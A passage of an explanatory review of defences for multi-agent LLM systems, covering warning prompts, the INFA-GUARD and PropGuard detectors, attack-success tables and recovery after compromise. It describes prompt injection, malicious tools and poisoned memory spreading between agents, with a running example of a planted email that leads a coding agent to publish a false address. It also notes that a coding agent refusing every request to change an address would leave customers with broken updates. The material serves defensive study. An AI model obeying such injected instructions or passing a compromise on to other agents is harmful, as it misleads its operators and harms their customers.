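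The results varied a lot between models. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which resisted half of the attacks with or without it. Both warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, reducing the share of failed attacks from 86.1% to 72.2% with one and 66.7% with the other. The averages for failed attacks have standard errors of two to three percentage points, so the ranking of the four defences is uncertain.

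Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that complying with odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and that they tested simple attacks in one setting. All the models date from 2024, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. More recent figures measure the drawbacks of structural limits such as multi-CaMeL, but not those of wariness.

Suppliers sometimes move their files, so a coding agent that refused every request to change an address would stop the stranger but also leave customers with broken updates. Before adding a warning like the one in *Mind Viruses*, the company should test it on legitimate requests to change an address.

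### Finding the infected agents

To quarantine a compromise, the company has to know which agents are affected. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier detectors looked only for the attacker and overlooked the honest agents it had already persuaded. In a preliminary test, they let attackers act for one round and then compared defences. By the third round, the attack's success rate was higher by 11% for poisoned memories and 30% for malicious tools when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the honest agents they had infected.

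INFA-GUARD converts each agent's replies into numbers and gives a trained network three things: the latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average so far. The network estimates the probability that an agent is an attacker and, separately, the probability that it is infected. Training also makes use of the fact that an infection has to arrive from a neighbour, by adding the penalty

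*i* × (1 − *a*)² × (1 − *n*)².

Here *i* is the agent's estimated chance of being infected, *a* is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and *n* is the highest infection probability among them. If *i* is 0.8 and *a* and *n* are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.52, because an infection with no source is implausible. If one neighbour has an attacker probability of 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

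This works only if the detector has a record of every link. If the company's diagram left out the notes file, the release agent would appear unconnected to the mail agent, and the detector might classify a real infection as a false alarm.

Once INFA-GUARD has identified the attackers and the infected agents, it has a model rewrite the infected agents' replies. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the least suspicious agent, including that agent's role, memory and tools. This makes sense in the tests with quiz questions, because all the agents answer the same question and any of them can stand in for another. But at the company, replacing the mail agent with a copy of the release agent would leave no agent to answer the mail, and would put an agent with permission to publish software in direct contact with strangers.

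### Tracing a compromise back to its source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the source of a compromise and then redo the work that depended on it. It records every agent's state in every round and picks the three states whose replies look most suspicious. A small model trained for the purpose searches outwards from each one through the messages, memories and tool results, and another model judges which of the states it finds are harmful. A harmful state with no harmful state before it counts as a source. PropGuard corrects the sources, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again, and has the affected agents repeat their later steps in order.

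Both papers tested teams of randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents over three rounds. The attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it may include some mistakes the attack didn't cause.

| Attack | No defence (INFA-GUARD paper) | INFA-GUARD (its own paper) | No defence (PropGuard paper) | INFA-GUARD (PropGuard paper) | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
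| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

INFA-GUARD did worse when its competitors tested it, most clearly against malicious tools, where the rate was 17.7% instead of the 2.1% in the INFA-GUARD paper. The gap in mathematics may arise because the two papers used different sets of questions. The other gaps are harder to explain, since Yan and colleagues say they followed the INFA-GUARD paper's set-up. The choice of repair model may matter. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents' own model, and instructed it to give the correct answer as it rewrote a reply. Some of INFA-GUARD's success may therefore come from having a better model answer the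 test questions. Until an independent group tests both systems, it is safer to conclude that both help than to rank them.

INFA-GUARD requires little extra computation. It increased the text that models had to read by 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%, compared with 227% and 75% for a defence that had an extra agent review every message. It also worked in larger teams without retraining, reducing the attack success rate from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. However, it has to be trained on labelled examples of attacks and observe at least one round of conversation before it can act, which may be too late if an agent can publish something during that round.

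PropGuard's search model was trained only on teams of agents with random links, but it also worked on chains, trees and stars. When PropGuard had access to only the agents' replies, and not their messages, memories and tool results, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 23.0%. A company that wants to trace a compromise therefore has to keep all of these records. When PropGuard cut off suspicious agents instead of repairing the source, the share of tool-attack tasks in which most agents resisted fell from 96.7% to 86.7%, apparently because this also removed useful information.

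In one example from the paper, the three most suspicious states all belonged to honest agents that the attackers had persuaded. PropGuard still traced the compromise back to every attacker, though it also flagged one innocent agent. Similarly, a release agent at the company that published a stranger's address could look far more suspicious than a mail agent that had written one polite note.

Neither paper measures how often its defence disrupts a team that isn't under attack. Most of the attacks also pushed agents towards wrong answers to questions that other agents could answer correctly. But none of the company's agents knows the component's true address, so a detector might see four agents agreeing.

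### Restoring the system

PropGuard can repeat a conversation because the conversation has had no effect outside the laboratory. If the company found the false address before the release, it could do much the same by marking the note as an unverified claim, withdrawing the task that came from it and having the coding agent start again from the old source code. After the release, the company could only publish a correction and warn customers.

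Yang and colleagues warn that "containment is not recovery". Removing the first compromised agent leaves behind whatever it passed on, which may include memories, files, credentials and new agents. To recover, an owner has to find all of these, withdraw any authority that came with them, repair the stored information and then check that the system is safe again. At the company, staff would have to pause all four agents, replace their credentials, and search the notes, skills and source code. Before restarting normal work, they could test the system by giving the planning agent a similar complaint and checking where the coding agent gets its address.

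Restoring a saved copy is simpler, but it also discards legitimate work. If the email arrived on Monday and staff discovered it on Friday, restoring Sunday's notes would erase everything the agents had learned about customers that week. With a record of where each note came from, staff could remove only the notes that depended on the email.

Researchers have tested recovery much less than prevention. Yang and colleagues examined 44 studies that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and only 16 of them tested a defence. Twenty of the 44 recorded everything the agents did, but only one of those also mapped which events depended on which others, which an owner would need to know to clean up after a compromise. Jing and colleagues likewise find less systematic work on isolating agents from each other and repairing their stored information than on attacks through users or web pages. They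 want tests of whether the record of a document's origin survives when an agent summarises the document, and whether a system recovers after someone corrupts its shared files.

In 42 of the 44 studies, the team of agents also stayed the same from start to finish, and in the other two a single administrator controlled any new agents. If the company added a fifth agent from an outside supplier and later found that it was compromised, these studies would offer little guidance on how to withdraw its access and everything it had passed on.
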